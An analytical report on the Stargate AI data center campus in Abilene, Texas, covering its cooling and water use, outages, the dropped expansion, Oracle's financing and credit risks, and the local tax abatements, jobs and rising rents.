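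Cleanview also argues that on-site gas failed to deliver the speed that justified it. At about the same time, Amazon began a grid-powered data center for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which passed one gigawatt of capacity in March 2026. Abilene then had about a fifth of that. The comparison shows that Abilene was slower, but not that gas caused the delay. Crusoe finished the gas plant before buildings 3 and 4 were ready, and the first two buildings, which used it, went up faster than any others Cleanview has measured. The larger substation was a more likely bottleneck for the later buildings. Without the gas plant, the campus would probably have had to wait for that substation before running more than two buildings at full power.

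The argument about cost is stronger. According to Cleanview, Chase Lochmiller told students at Stanford that Crusoe's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. Cleanview estimates that an ordinary data center costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips.

### Cooling and water

In the racks, liquid absorbs the chips' heat as it flows through metal plates that sit on them. Pumps move the heat out of the building to the chillers, where refrigeration equipment and fans pass it to the outside air. The cooled liquid returns to the racks. Husch Blackwell describes this as a closed loop with no evaporation. Some equipment depends on air cooling, and Crusoe designed the buildings for both liquid and air cooling.

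Some data centers cool themselves by trickling water through a tower, where part of it evaporates and carries heat away. Each liter that evaporates removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing 824 megawatts this way would take nearly 8 million gallons of water a day at full load.

The Abilene campus needs far less water. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that each building's cooling loop needs a one-time fill of about two Olympic swimming pools of water. That is roughly 1.3 million gallons per building, or 10.6 million for all eight. OpenAI expects the finished campus's cooling system to use about as much water in a year as four average households. At 300 gallons a day for a typical American household, that is about 440,000 gallons a year.

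The yearly water figure is a forecast by the data center's user, and it covers only the cooling system. Water used by thousands of construction workers and the permanent staff, or to clean the cooling loop, would add to it. A low figure is still plausible because water in sealed pipes needs little replacement. A large leak or a decision to drain and refill the system would raise the total most, since refilling one building would take about as much water as three years of normal operation of the whole campus.

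### Outages and what OpenAI runs there

In the campus's first winter, extreme weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment and caused an outage of several days, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* reports that "several buildings" went offline, but only two were running at the time.

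The Information reported somewhat worse problems. According to Cleanview's summary of its reporting, the site went offline "for days at a time" because of problems with both power and cooling equipment, which suggests more than one outage. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's approach of failing and iterating "has definitely not been cheap." The accounts agree that there was a cooling problem and that days were lost. How the cold stopped the equipment is not public. One possibility is that the pumps lost power and water froze in outdoor pipes, which would connect the power and cooling problems.

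At the costs estimated earlier for idle chips, losing both buildings for a day would have wasted about $3.6 million to $6.7 million of the chips' useful life. Oracle owns the chips, so it would bear that loss first. Whether it could recover any of the loss from the joint venture or Crusoe depends on the reliability terms in its contracts.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene despite the outages. On the September earnings call, Magouyrk said that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model OpenAI had already released, "was trained at our site in Abilene." Oracle was still installing chips for buildings 4 to 6 over the summer, so much of the training probably used half the campus or less. The computers have also run finished models for users since the first phase opened, but neither company has published how much of the campus does each kind of work.

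## The dropped expansion and the lenders' doubts, September 2025 to November 2026

### The expansion that OpenAI declined

When phase one opened in September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI were already considering a larger site. In a fact sheet of 23 September, Oracle (2025) mentioned a "potential additional expansion of 600 megawatts" near the campus. The same day, the companies announced three new data center sites in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and the Midwest, without calling them "potential." The plans followed a July 2025 agreement to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI beyond the campus.

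Crusoe started work on the expansion before it had a signed tenant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) dates the first land clearing for two more buildings to 2 November 2025. On 6 March 2026, news broke that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to drawn-out financing negotiations and OpenAI's changing needs.

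The decision did not affect the eight buildings. The joint venture had already raised the $15 billion for them and Oracle had leased them all, but the companies never finalized a lease for the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Within hours, social media accounts had shortened the news to "canceled," which made it sound as if OpenAI was leaving Abilene.

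Oracle responded on 9 March with a post calling the reports "false and incorrect." It wrote that two buildings were fully operational, that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep," and that it had finished leasing the 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). This did not contradict Bloomberg, because Oracle did not mention the expansion. Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, answered that the two companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" but that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track. A day later Oracle added that any claim of a delay to the planned capacity in Abilene was inaccurate, although by the end of the month news reports gave the completion date as the end of 2026 instead of mid-2026. Oracle may have replied so forcefully because shareholders were suing it over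 its disclosures about the buildout.

OpenAI confirmed that it had turned the expansion down. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations" (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, Associated Press). Katti said OpenAI had more than half a dozen other sites under development. Crusoe said it had expected to expand with Oracle and OpenAI, but the two companies signed deals with other developers, according to TechSpot.

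The Information reported that the "real reason" was electricity, which would not reach the expansion site for about a year. Epoch AI's later estimates support this, with the two buildings expected to open in September and November 2027, at least 18 months after OpenAI declined them. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia would by then be selling Vera Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips, so OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware. That argument is weaker, because a building that opens late can hold newer chips, and Epoch AI expects Rubin chips in these two. OpenAI more likely wanted the capacity sooner than Abilene could provide it.

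The role of financing is harder to judge because nobody has described the terms under discussion. But Crusoe leased the same land to another company within three weeks, so the difficulty probably had more to do with Oracle's finances than with the site.

### Microsoft's two buildings

Meta was the first company reported to be interested. Bloomberg wrote that Meta was considering a lease and that Nvidia had helped set up the talks with Crusoe. Tom's Hardware, summarizing the reporting, said Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space, hoping to keep out chips from its competitor AMD. Nvidia was also a shareholder in Crusoe.

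Meta did not take the space. On 24 March, *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene* (Shih, 2026) cited reports that Microsoft would lease 700 megawatts there. Three days later, Crusoe confirmed that it would build two buildings and a power plant for Microsoft.

The 900 megawatts that some accounts give as the size of this deal is the capacity of the new power plant. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of the two buildings at 672 megawatts, close to the 700 that Shih gives. The plant's capacity is about 1.3 times the IT power, leaving enough for cooling and other overhead. Adding the 900 megawatts to the campus's 1.2 gigawatts gives the 2.1 gigawatts that Crusoe now advertises for all ten buildings.

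Each of the two new buildings has 336 megawatts of IT power, more than three times as much as each of the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the two cost $25.5 billion, including the computers. The $15 billion does not pay for the new buildings or their computers, and Oracle's lease does not cover them.

Microsoft was once the go-between in Abilene. It still owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in March 2026, O'Brien reports, but it will probably use the new buildings itself.

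### Blue Owl and the Michigan site

Investors had been nervous about Oracle's projects for months before the company gave up the expansion. According to Fortune (2025), the Bank of England was reviewing lending to data centers in December 2025 because it was concerned about the amount of spending and borrowing. Michelle Russell-Dowe of the asset manager Schroders Capital told the magazine that her firm disliked some of the new financing vehicles, in which the owner can swap the underlying assets every few years, because they were hard to assess.

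That month Blue Owl, which had probably supplied most of the owners' money in Abilene, stayed out of a similar project. The developer Related Digital was planning a data center of more than one gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan, with Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as the user. According to w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* (2025), Blue Owl had been expected to arrange about $10 billion and invest a large amount of equity. On 17 December Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl would not invest any equity, and Oracle's shares fell sharply. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) reported that the project was largely proceeding as expected.

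The Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had pulled out over unfavorable debt terms, according to The American Bazaar. w.media also mentions Oracle's rising debt and the risk of construction delays. But Oracle's spokesperson, Michael Egbert, said that Related Digital had "selected the best equity partner from a competitive group of options." Both explanations could be true. If lenders were demanding higher interest, Blue Owl would have earned less on its equity, and Related Digital could have chosen an investor willing to accept a lower return.

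Related Digital completed the $16 billion financing on 24 April 2026, two months after construction began. Funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone invested about $2 billion in equity, and Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds. Arámburo (2026) reports in *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* that Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought about $10 billion of the bonds.

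The Michigan bonds are long-term and fixed-rate, so the owners there do not have to replace a bank construction loan when the buildings open. The Abilene owners do, unless they have already replaced theirs. The Michigan sale shows that Oracle's projects could still raise very large sums, but a single investor bought about 70 percent of the bonds.

### New Mexico

Blue Owl invested in Oracle's site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, a 1,400-acre campus called Project Jupiter. Blue Owl also owns the site's developer, Stack Infrastructure. In November 2025 about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for construction, and the four leading the deal planned to sell the debt to others, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025).

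*甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a short item on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, reported that by 18 September 2026 banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting prices of 89 to 91 cents for each dollar of these loans. Its headline attributes the fall to local opposition. Healthy loans usually trade close to 100 cents. At 90 cents, an $18 billion loan would be worth $1.8 billion less than the banks had lent. Someone who bought at that price and was repaid in full four years later would earn about 2.7 percentage points a year on top of the interest, which is roughly the extra return investors wanted for taking on the risk. It is unclear from the quotes how much of the debt was sold at those prices.

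The project's main problem was power. Oracle planned to burn gas in turbines on the site. In April, Oracle (2026) announced that it would instead use up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel cells still need gas, and the planned pipeline ran late. Opponents also challenged the site's water and air permits, according to KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*.

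On 24 September news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause excuses a party from some of its duties when events beyond its control interfere. A source told Reuters that Oracle was responsible for securing power and could not end the lease under any circumstances. According to the Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), Oracle also pays the costs of the project's debt.

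The notice would let Oracle pay a lower, development-stage rent for longer if the site is not ready in 2028. Blue Owl earns 9 percent a year on its roughly $3 billion of equity in the project during development and expects about 11 percent afterward. The difference is roughly $60 million for each year of delay, which is small for Oracle, which spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in one quarter. Even so, Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent that day. Investors were probably worried about a long delay, and perhaps about similar delays elsewhere.

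Oracle said the project was still on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change its financial commitments. Before the notice, in December 2025, Bloomberg had reported that Oracle was delaying some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher, told Fortune (2025) that Project Jupiter was a likely candidate for delay. Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that construction was continuing in October 2026 while another permit proceeding ran late.

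The New Mexico loans are the closest thing to a market price for Abilene's, since Oracle is the tenant at both sites. But Abilene's loans should be worth more, because the site has its grid connection, its gas plant and nearly all its buildings, as well as more equity to absorb losses.

| Site | Debt | Known equity | Debt as share of total | Main lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, October 2024 and May 2025 | $9.4 billion | up to $5.6 billion | 63% | Banks led by JPMorgan |
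| New Mexico, November 2025 | $18 billion | about $3 billion | 86% | About 20 banks |
| Michigan, April 2026 | $14 billion | about $2 billion | 88% | Bond investors, mainly Pimco |

The shares for New Mexico and Michigan are approximate, since other owners may have contributed unreported money. Even so, the later projects seem to have borrowed far more for each dollar of equity. Doubts about Oracle did not lead these lenders to require more equity. They may have asked for higher interest or stronger promises from Oracle, such as its duty to cover the debt costs in New Mexico.

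The earlier Abilene example assumed rent of 8 percent of the campus's cost, which left the owners only 3.6 percent a year on their investment after loan repayments. Blue Owl's 11 percent return in New Mexico is a "levered yield," which usually means income after interest but before repaying any of the loan. On that measure, the Abilene example gives 10.5 percent in the first year, so the assumed rent is more realistic than the 3.6 percent made it look.

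### Oracle's credit

The credit rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on 9 July 2026. This is the lowest investment-grade rating, one step above junk. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds outstanding, second only to Amazon among nonfinancial companies in a major index of US corporate bonds, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the fiscal year that ended in May, Oracle spent nearly $24 billion more than its operations brought in, and S&P thought the shortfall could grow to $42 billion.

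S&P acknowledged that Oracle's finances did not meet its usual investment-grade standards, but it kept the company at investment grade because it expects the AI contracts to produce cash from their third year onward. The outlook is stable, but S&P could lower the rating again if Oracle's debt grows relative to its earnings or if the company has no free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) in 2028. Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, calls the decision too generous in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026). Koharki points out that S&P had to raise its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion and admitted to "playing catch up."

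The new forecast may also be too low. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the quarter from June to August 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it would spend $114 billion in a year. Free cash flow for the quarter was minus $5 billion. Dubitsky (2026) argues in *AI Patient Zero* that this was better than the previous year's average, but that nearly half of the quarter's operating cash came from customers paying in advance.

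Dubitsky is one of Oracle's harshest critics and thinks its credit rating should be about six steps lower. He puts its debt at $135 billion in November 2026, plus about $300 billion of binding commitments to lease buildings and buy equipment. Oracle had $664 billion of signed contracts for future revenue at the end of August, and he estimates that about 45 percent depended on OpenAI. That share is just under $300 billion, about the reported size of OpenAI's contract with Oracle.

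Credit default swaps on Oracle's debt, which pay out if the company defaults, had also become more expensive. Dubitsky writes that they cost about 3 percent of the insured amount per year in mid-November 2026, up from less than 0.6 percent a year earlier. Under the common assumption that creditors would recover 40 cents on the dollar, that price implies a 5 percent chance of default each year, or about 23 percent over five years. The real probability is probably lower, because sellers of the swaps also charge for bearing the risk. But the fivefold increase is significant, and S&P, which still rates Oracle investment grade, is more optimistic than the market.

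Oracle's rent in Abilene does not depend on its credit rating, but the lease is now worth less as security because lenders think Oracle is more likely to become unable to pay.

### How the general risks apply to Abilene

In a March presentation, *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that financing data centers through separate companies moves risk without eliminating it. He expects the five big hyperscalers to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They therefore rent more buildings from project companies, which can borrow heavily against the rent. He says this increases leverage and makes risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' own credit ratings. S&P downgraded Oracle anyway, so Oracle got less of that protection than he suggests.

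His concern about relying on a few tenants applies to Abilene, which has one tenant and one user. The usual reply is that the tenant has promised enough rent to repay the debt. The rating agency Fitch made this argument about Polaris Forge 2, a $3 billion data center leased to an Oracle subsidiary for 15 years. Fitch said the rent over the lease would cover the debt, "eliminating renewal risk," according to Project Finance International's *DC deals go short*.

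But Fitch still gave that project's bonds a junk rating, BB-, three steps below investment grade. If a lease outlasts the loan, the owners do not have to find another tenant to repay it, but they are still at risk if the tenant runs out of money. The Abilene campus probably deserves a better rating than Polaris Forge 2 because it is larger, is nearly complete and has less debt for its size, but it depends on the same company.

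Oracle in turn depends on OpenAI. Dubitsky notes that Oracle's leases generally run much longer than its customers' contracts. He also writes that OpenAI raised $11 billion on 6 November 2026 after reportedly seeking at least $30 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so investors still had confidence in the company. But it needs to keep raising money to pay for its computing contracts, including the one for Abilene.

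The clearest example of obsolescence is next door, where Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's two buildings will have the computing power of 1.48 million H100s, 45 percent more than the entire campus, while using 18 percent less IT power. Once they open in late 2027, those buildings will do almost 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt as Oracle's. Most of that difference comes from the chips, which Oracle can replace as long as its buildings can power and cool the newer racks. Before the lease ends, obsolescence would hurt the joint venture only if Oracle defaulted and a new tenant wanted more modern buildings.

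All eight buildings in Abilene were probably running by the end of November 2026, so delay is no longer much of a risk there. This gives Abilene a strong advantage over New Mexico, where lenders still have to worry about gas, permits and construction.

The campus's potential sale price is more uncertain. Microsoft's quick deal shows that at least one very creditworthy company wanted to be in Abilene, even with a long wait for power. Meta had also been interested. This demand should reassure the lenders, because the campus would be worth little if Oracle left and no other company wanted to lease it.

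A tenant replacing Oracle would be in a different position from Microsoft, though. Microsoft leased land where Crusoe could put up two very large buildings to Microsoft's requirements, while the replacement would get eight smaller ones that Crusoe designed in 2024. Microsoft also signed when demand for computing was high, and demand would probably be much weaker if Oracle defaulted.

Van Nieuwerburgh's last concern is obligations that outsiders cannot easily see. Oracle had $248 billion of lease commitments for data centers and cloud capacity at the end of November 2025, almost two and a half times as much as in August, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Its bonds made up less than half of what it had promised to pay. Companies disclose such lease commitments in the notes to their accounts but do not count a lease as a liability on the balance sheet until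 it begins.

Some of the Abilene terms are also undisclosed, including any guarantees that Crusoe or Oracle gave. Oracle has no right to exit its New Mexico lease, which suggests that it may have accepted equally strict terms in Abilene. That would be good for the banks. But Oracle signed the two leases at different times, and the sites' owners may have had different bargaining power.

### Crusoe's own standing

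Crusoe's valuation rose sharply while the campus was being built. In October 2025 the company raised $1.38 billion at a valuation of more than $10 billion, over three times its value in late 2024. Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala Capital, an Abu Dhabi investor, led the round, and Nvidia took part, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025). In September 2026 Crusoe raised another $3.9 billion at a valuation of about $30.9 billion. The two rounds raised $5.3 billion, nearly as much as the Abilene project received from all sources other than bank loans.

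Part of the new money is for Spark, small modular data centers that Crusoe builds in a factory and trucks to places with spare electricity. They are meant for running finished AI models, which does not require hundreds of thousands of chips in one place. "You don't actually need an Abilene to do that," Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal. This suggests that large sites could face more competition for work other than training models, though it does not make the Abilene campus less useful for training.

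Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass had been planning a very large data center in Wyoming. In June 2026 Crusoe said it had paused the plan, after failing to win customers including Google, according to Collins (2026), in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*. On 6 November Crusoe announced that Google had bought the site. It presented the sale as the completion of its work there, which had included choosing the location, getting government approvals and planning the power supply.

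Crusoe did not publish the price, so it may have made a good profit. But its role ended before construction, so it will not earn fees from building and running the data center. Google apparently had no general objection to working with Crusoe, which is also developing a campus for it in Armstrong County, Texas. The Wyoming site was probably worth more to Google than the terms Crusoe first offered.

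Crusoe's finances matter to Abilene mainly if it promised to complete the buildings or cover extra costs. With a valuation of $30.9 billion, it can honor such a promise far more easily than when it was valued at $2.8 billion, but it also has many more projects to support. In November it said it had more than six gigawatts under contract. At the $19.2 billion per gigawatt that Lochmiller once quoted, six gigawatts would cost about $115 billion, nearly four times Crusoe's valuation. Landlords, banks and funds will provide most of that, as they did in Abilene, but Crusoe could still get into difficulty if several projects ran over budget at once. Most of that danger has passed for Abilene, because little construction remains there.

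In October 2026, Crusoe and Neuberger Specialty Finance announced a $700 million credit facility to pay for power infrastructure at Crusoe's data centers. The announcement's title does not mention Abilene, and nothing suggests that the money replaced any of JPMorgan's construction loans.

### Replacing the construction loans

It is unclear whether the joint venture has refinanced its construction loans or whether the banks have sold their shares of them. Either could have happened without a public announcement. If the banks sold their shares, the joint venture would still owe the same amount on the same terms.

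The owners had little reason to refinance all eight buildings at once before November 2026, since the last two were not yet in use. They could have refinanced the first two sooner, because those had been running since the end of 2025. A three-year loan would come due in January 2028 for phase one and May 2028 for phase two. That is about when S&P expects Oracle to start generating free cash flow, so the joint venture may have to look for new lenders just as Oracle's rating is in question.

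The Michigan financing is a model for the new debt. Pimco and other bond investors lent long-term against a building that did not yet exist, with very little equity to absorb losses first. A finished campus in Abilene should be easier to finance on the same lease terms. But the Michigan investors bought their bonds before S&P downgraded Oracle, and many insurers and pension funds limit their holdings of debt rated close to or below the junk threshold.

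The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose by about 2.4 percentage points in a year, which gives a rough idea of what the downgrade could cost the owners. If the interest rate on a new $9.4 billion loan rose as much, from the 6.5 percent assumed earlier to 8.9 percent, the yearly payment over 15 years would go from $1.0 billion to $1.16 billion. With rent of $1.2 billion, the owners would keep about $40 million a year instead of $200 million.

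The increase would probably be smaller, because lenders to the joint venture can take the buildings if Oracle defaults, while Oracle's bondholders cannot. The owners could also borrow less and leave more of their own money in the campus, or ask the banks to extend the existing loans until Oracle's finances improve. If they sold the campus instead, the buyer would face the same lenders, so it would offer less.

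## What the project brought to Abilene and what it cost the city

Abilene gave up most of its property tax on the campus to attract the project, and Taylor County, which surrounds the city, also agreed to a tax break. In return, they expected jobs, customers for local businesses and the property tax they had not waived.

### The property tax abatements

In a tax abatement, a local government exempts part of a property's value from tax for a set time if the owner makes agreed improvements. Under the Texas Legislature's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act*, a city or county must adopt guidelines before signing an abatement agreement. The law limits each agreement to 10 years, according to the text reprinted by O'Connor, a property tax consultancy.

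The Abilene agreements began with Lancium's bitcoin plan. In 2021 Lancium and its future customers promised to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years, according to the state's economic development association (TEDC, 2021). The city annexed the land, which allowed it to tax whatever Lancium built there, and the city and county granted their first tax abatements in over a decade, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's award entry, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). The city and county amended the agreements in June 2024, when construction of the data center began, and again in 2025 to cover more buildings and bring in other companies such as Crusoe.

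Most of the city's 2025 tax abatements are for 85 percent, according to *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026), a TIME article based partly on the agreements. To qualify, the project must invest more than $3 billion and employ over 400 people at $57,600 a year each. The buildings alone cost about five times the required investment, so that condition is easy to meet, and the jobs condition is harder.

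In August 2025 the council replaced the campus's original agreement with 14 separate ones. An automated summary of the meeting, *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025), describes two 10-year agreements for buildings 1 and 2 together and two for each of the other six. Two consecutive agreements would give each building 20 years of tax relief without breaking the 10-year limit. Quartz (2026) reports that the city collects 15 percent during the first decade but gives no figure for the second, which may differ. The summary also notes that a tenant will not be penalized if the developer defaults, so Oracle would be protected if Crusoe defaulted.

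The tax the city receives is:

tax received = taxable value × tax rate × (1 − abated share)

If the city's property tax rate were a round 0.75 percent, the full tax on $1 billion of property would be $7.5 million a year. With an 85 percent abatement, the owner would save $6.375 million and the city would receive $1.125 million. Each additional tenth of a percentage point in the rate would add $1 million to the full tax and $150,000 to what the city receives.

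Schools can probably tax the campus at full value. The state has granted all eight buildings its sales tax exemption, and a data center with that exemption cannot also have a Chapter 313 agreement, which limits the property value that a school district can tax. John Kuhn, the superintendent of Abilene's school district, called the projects "a game-changer" that could lower average school taxes and let the district borrow to modernize its buildings. But Texas reduces state aid to districts as their property wealth grows, so the schools will not keep all the extra revenue.

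### How much tax the city gives up

Estimates of the city's revenue differ widely. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) estimates that property tax on all eight buildings will bring in $22.6 million a year for the city and $18.0 million a year for the county over 20 years. Quartz reports that Robert Hanna, the city manager, estimates the city's revenue at about $90 million over 20 years, or $4.5 million a year.

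Hanna may have been counting only the first two of the eight buildings, since four times his figure is $18 million, fairly close to the development corporation's estimate for all eight. Brian Yates, a council member, also spoke of about $4 million when he defended the abatements at a February meeting. Oracle's estimate of $30 million a year is higher, but it seems to include money from the influx of workers as well as property tax.

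If $22.6 million is the 15 percent of the tax that the city keeps, the full tax would be about $151 million a year and the abatement would be worth $128 million a year. The development corporation says $22.6 million equals 32 percent of the city's budgeted property tax revenue, which would put that revenue at about $71 million. The city would therefore be giving up nearly twice what it collects from all other property, or $320,000 a year for each of the 400 promised jobs.

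Oracle probably gets most of the saving. It owns the computers, and if its lease is triple-net, it also pays the property tax on the buildings.

The $128 million is a loss only if the project would have come to Abilene without the abatement. Yates argued that it would not have: "It's between $4 million or zero." Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies such incentives, has questioned this argument and told TIME that the industry was "vastly overstating" data centers' fiscal benefits. Dick Lavine, a former analyst for the left-leaning group Every Texan, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that land and energy matter much more to companies than tax rates, though the industry says the tax breaks are crucial.

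With an 85 percent abatement, the city is certain to get 15 percent of the property tax. Without one, it would get the full tax if the project came and nothing if it went elsewhere. Counting only property tax, the abatement was therefore worth granting only if the project had less than a 15 percent chance of coming without it. Counting jobs and school taxes makes the city's decision easier to defend, because it would lose those too if the project went elsewhere.

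The chance that phase two would have been built in Abilene without the abatement was probably well above 15 percent. By 2025 the site had a substation and two buildings under construction, and few other places could have offered power as soon. At the costs estimated earlier for idle chips, a year of the abatement is worth about as much to Oracle as five to nine days of the campus's computing, so Oracle would be unlikely to accept months of delay to avoid the tax. The city's case that the abatement was needed is stronger for 2021, when Lancium could have chosen many other windy parts of West Texas.

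### The state sales tax exemption

Texas also exempts large data centers for 20 years from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling systems, electrical equipment, software and electricity. To qualify, a large project must have at least 250,000 square feet, $500 million of investment within five years and 40 new jobs in the county, according to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*.

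The Texas Comptroller's register, *Data Centers in Texas*, lists each of the eight buildings as a separate project with Oracle as the occupant. The registrations for Buildings 1 and 2 took effect on 26 May 2022, when Lancium was still planning to mine bitcoin there. Those for Buildings 4 to 8 took effect on 16 March 2025, two days before Crusoe announced that it had started phase two. If the state's job requirement applies to each registration, the campus needs 320 jobs, fewer than the city requires.

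The exemption is probably worth more than $1 billion. Oracle would save about $1.3 billion in tax on the computers alone if they cost $21.5 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, or $2.5 billion if they cost the reported $40 billion. It could save more whenever it replaced its chips during the 20-year exemption. The state bears this cost, which is about three to five times the $452 million in property tax that the development corporation expects the city to collect over 20 years.

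Whether local sales tax applies is less clear. One passage in the Comptroller's rules requires sellers to collect it, but another describes qualifying purchases for large projects as exempt from sales tax, without limiting the exemption to the state's share. A local tax of 1 percent on $21.5 billion of computers would bring in $215 million.

In April 2026 the Comptroller's office expected the exemption to cost Texas at least $3.1 billion over two years. The Texas Tribune's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026) described that figure as probably a vast underestimate. By July the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers in the program, according to testimony reported by The Texas Tribune (2026). Six had broken the terms, at least four of them by creating too few jobs. The Comptroller audits each project after five years, so the audit of buildings 1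 and 2 would be due in May 2027. An owner or occupant that loses the exemption owes the unpaid tax with interest and penalties.

### The $1 billion estimate and the jobs

When Crusoe announced the phase one joint venture in October 2024, it wrote that the two buildings would contribute nearly $1 billion to the local economy over 20 years and create "almost a hundred local jobs." The $1 billion figure was the development corporation's estimate, and Crusoe (2025) described it as "direct and indirect economic impact." The development corporation raised its estimates to more than $4 billion and 400 jobs for all eight buildings.

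Studies of this kind normally start with what a project spends locally on wages, supplies and services. They then add what its suppliers spend at other local firms, and sometimes what all the workers spend in shops and restaurants. They can count the same dollar several times as it passes from one business to the next. The total measures economic activity, only a small part of which reaches the city's budget.

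The promised jobs account for little of the total. A hundred people earning $57,600 would receive $115 million over 20 years, about 12 percent of the $1 billion. For the whole campus, 400 such salaries would total $461 million, and expected city and county property taxes would add $812 million. Together they make up less than a third of the $4 billion. The rest would have to come from higher salaries, other local purchases and repeated spending. The development corporation also quotes the economist Ray Perryman, who expects $330.6 million of gross product a year once the campus is fully operating. Over 20 years that would be $6.6 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

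Impact studies usually omit the abated tax and costs such as road repairs, extra police and medical services, and higher rents. They often don't account for what would have happened without the project, including whether the new employees already had jobs in Abilene. Daniel Yue, a Georgia Tech economist who studied US counties where data centers had opened, told KERA News in *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* (2026) that whether they help depends on where people live. The interview describes the effect as "modest."

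Construction has employed far more people than the finished campus will. About 2,000 people worked on the site each day in March 2025, and more than 3,000 by that summer, when the development corporation expected the number to approach 5,000. Oracle later counted 9,000 construction jobs, which may include everyone who had ever worked there. It expects 1,000 long-term jobs, two and a half times the development corporation's figure. Oracle may be including contractors or jobs in the Microsoft buildings, or it may be more optimistic.

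### What the city has received so far

The clearest gain has been in sales tax. Doug Peters, head of the local Chamber of Commerce, said Abilene's sales tax revenue was 40 percent higher in 2025 than its average over the previous four years, and he credited the data center workers. That revenue could fall quickly when they leave. Property tax revenue should last longer, but it grows only as the buildings and computers are added to the tax rolls. A single year of revenue from either tax is little help in judging the 20-year estimates.

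Chow reports that Abilene's streets need $110 million of repairs and that the latest city budget had $7 million for them. If the campus really pays $22.6 million a year and the city spends it all on streets, clearing the backlog would take about five years, not counting the damage from construction trucks.

Misty Mayo, who runs the development corporation, made the case for the project in Oracle's *‘Mid-Sized and Mighty’* (2026) by describing blighted hotels that were now full and a friend with a small taxi business who had to rent six more cars. Local businesses gave mixed answers to KUT News, an Austin public radio station. An employee at the brewery Grain Theory had noticed many customers from the data center, but staff at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had seen no increase. Arlene Kasselman, who owns a bookstore, said downtown was busier but thought the growth had started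 long before the project.

### The housing shortage

*Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, a KUT investigation (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026), found that the workers who filled the hotels had also made it much harder for residents to find a home. Zillow, a property listings company, put the average rent in Abilene at almost $2,600 a month in August 2026. That was nearly 50 percent more than a year earlier, and more than renters paid in Austin.

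| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly rent, Zillow | About $1,400 in early 2025 | $2,395 in February 2026, almost $2,600 in August |
| Housing voucher clients placed within 90 days | 80% in past years | About 50% by early 2026 |
| Time for one caseworker to house a client | About 45 days | About 90 days by early 2026, up to six months by August |

The rents are averages for homes on the market, so tenants with existing leases may pay much less until they renew. But someone earning the $57,600 that the abatements require would spend 54 percent of their pre-tax pay on a $2,600 rent.

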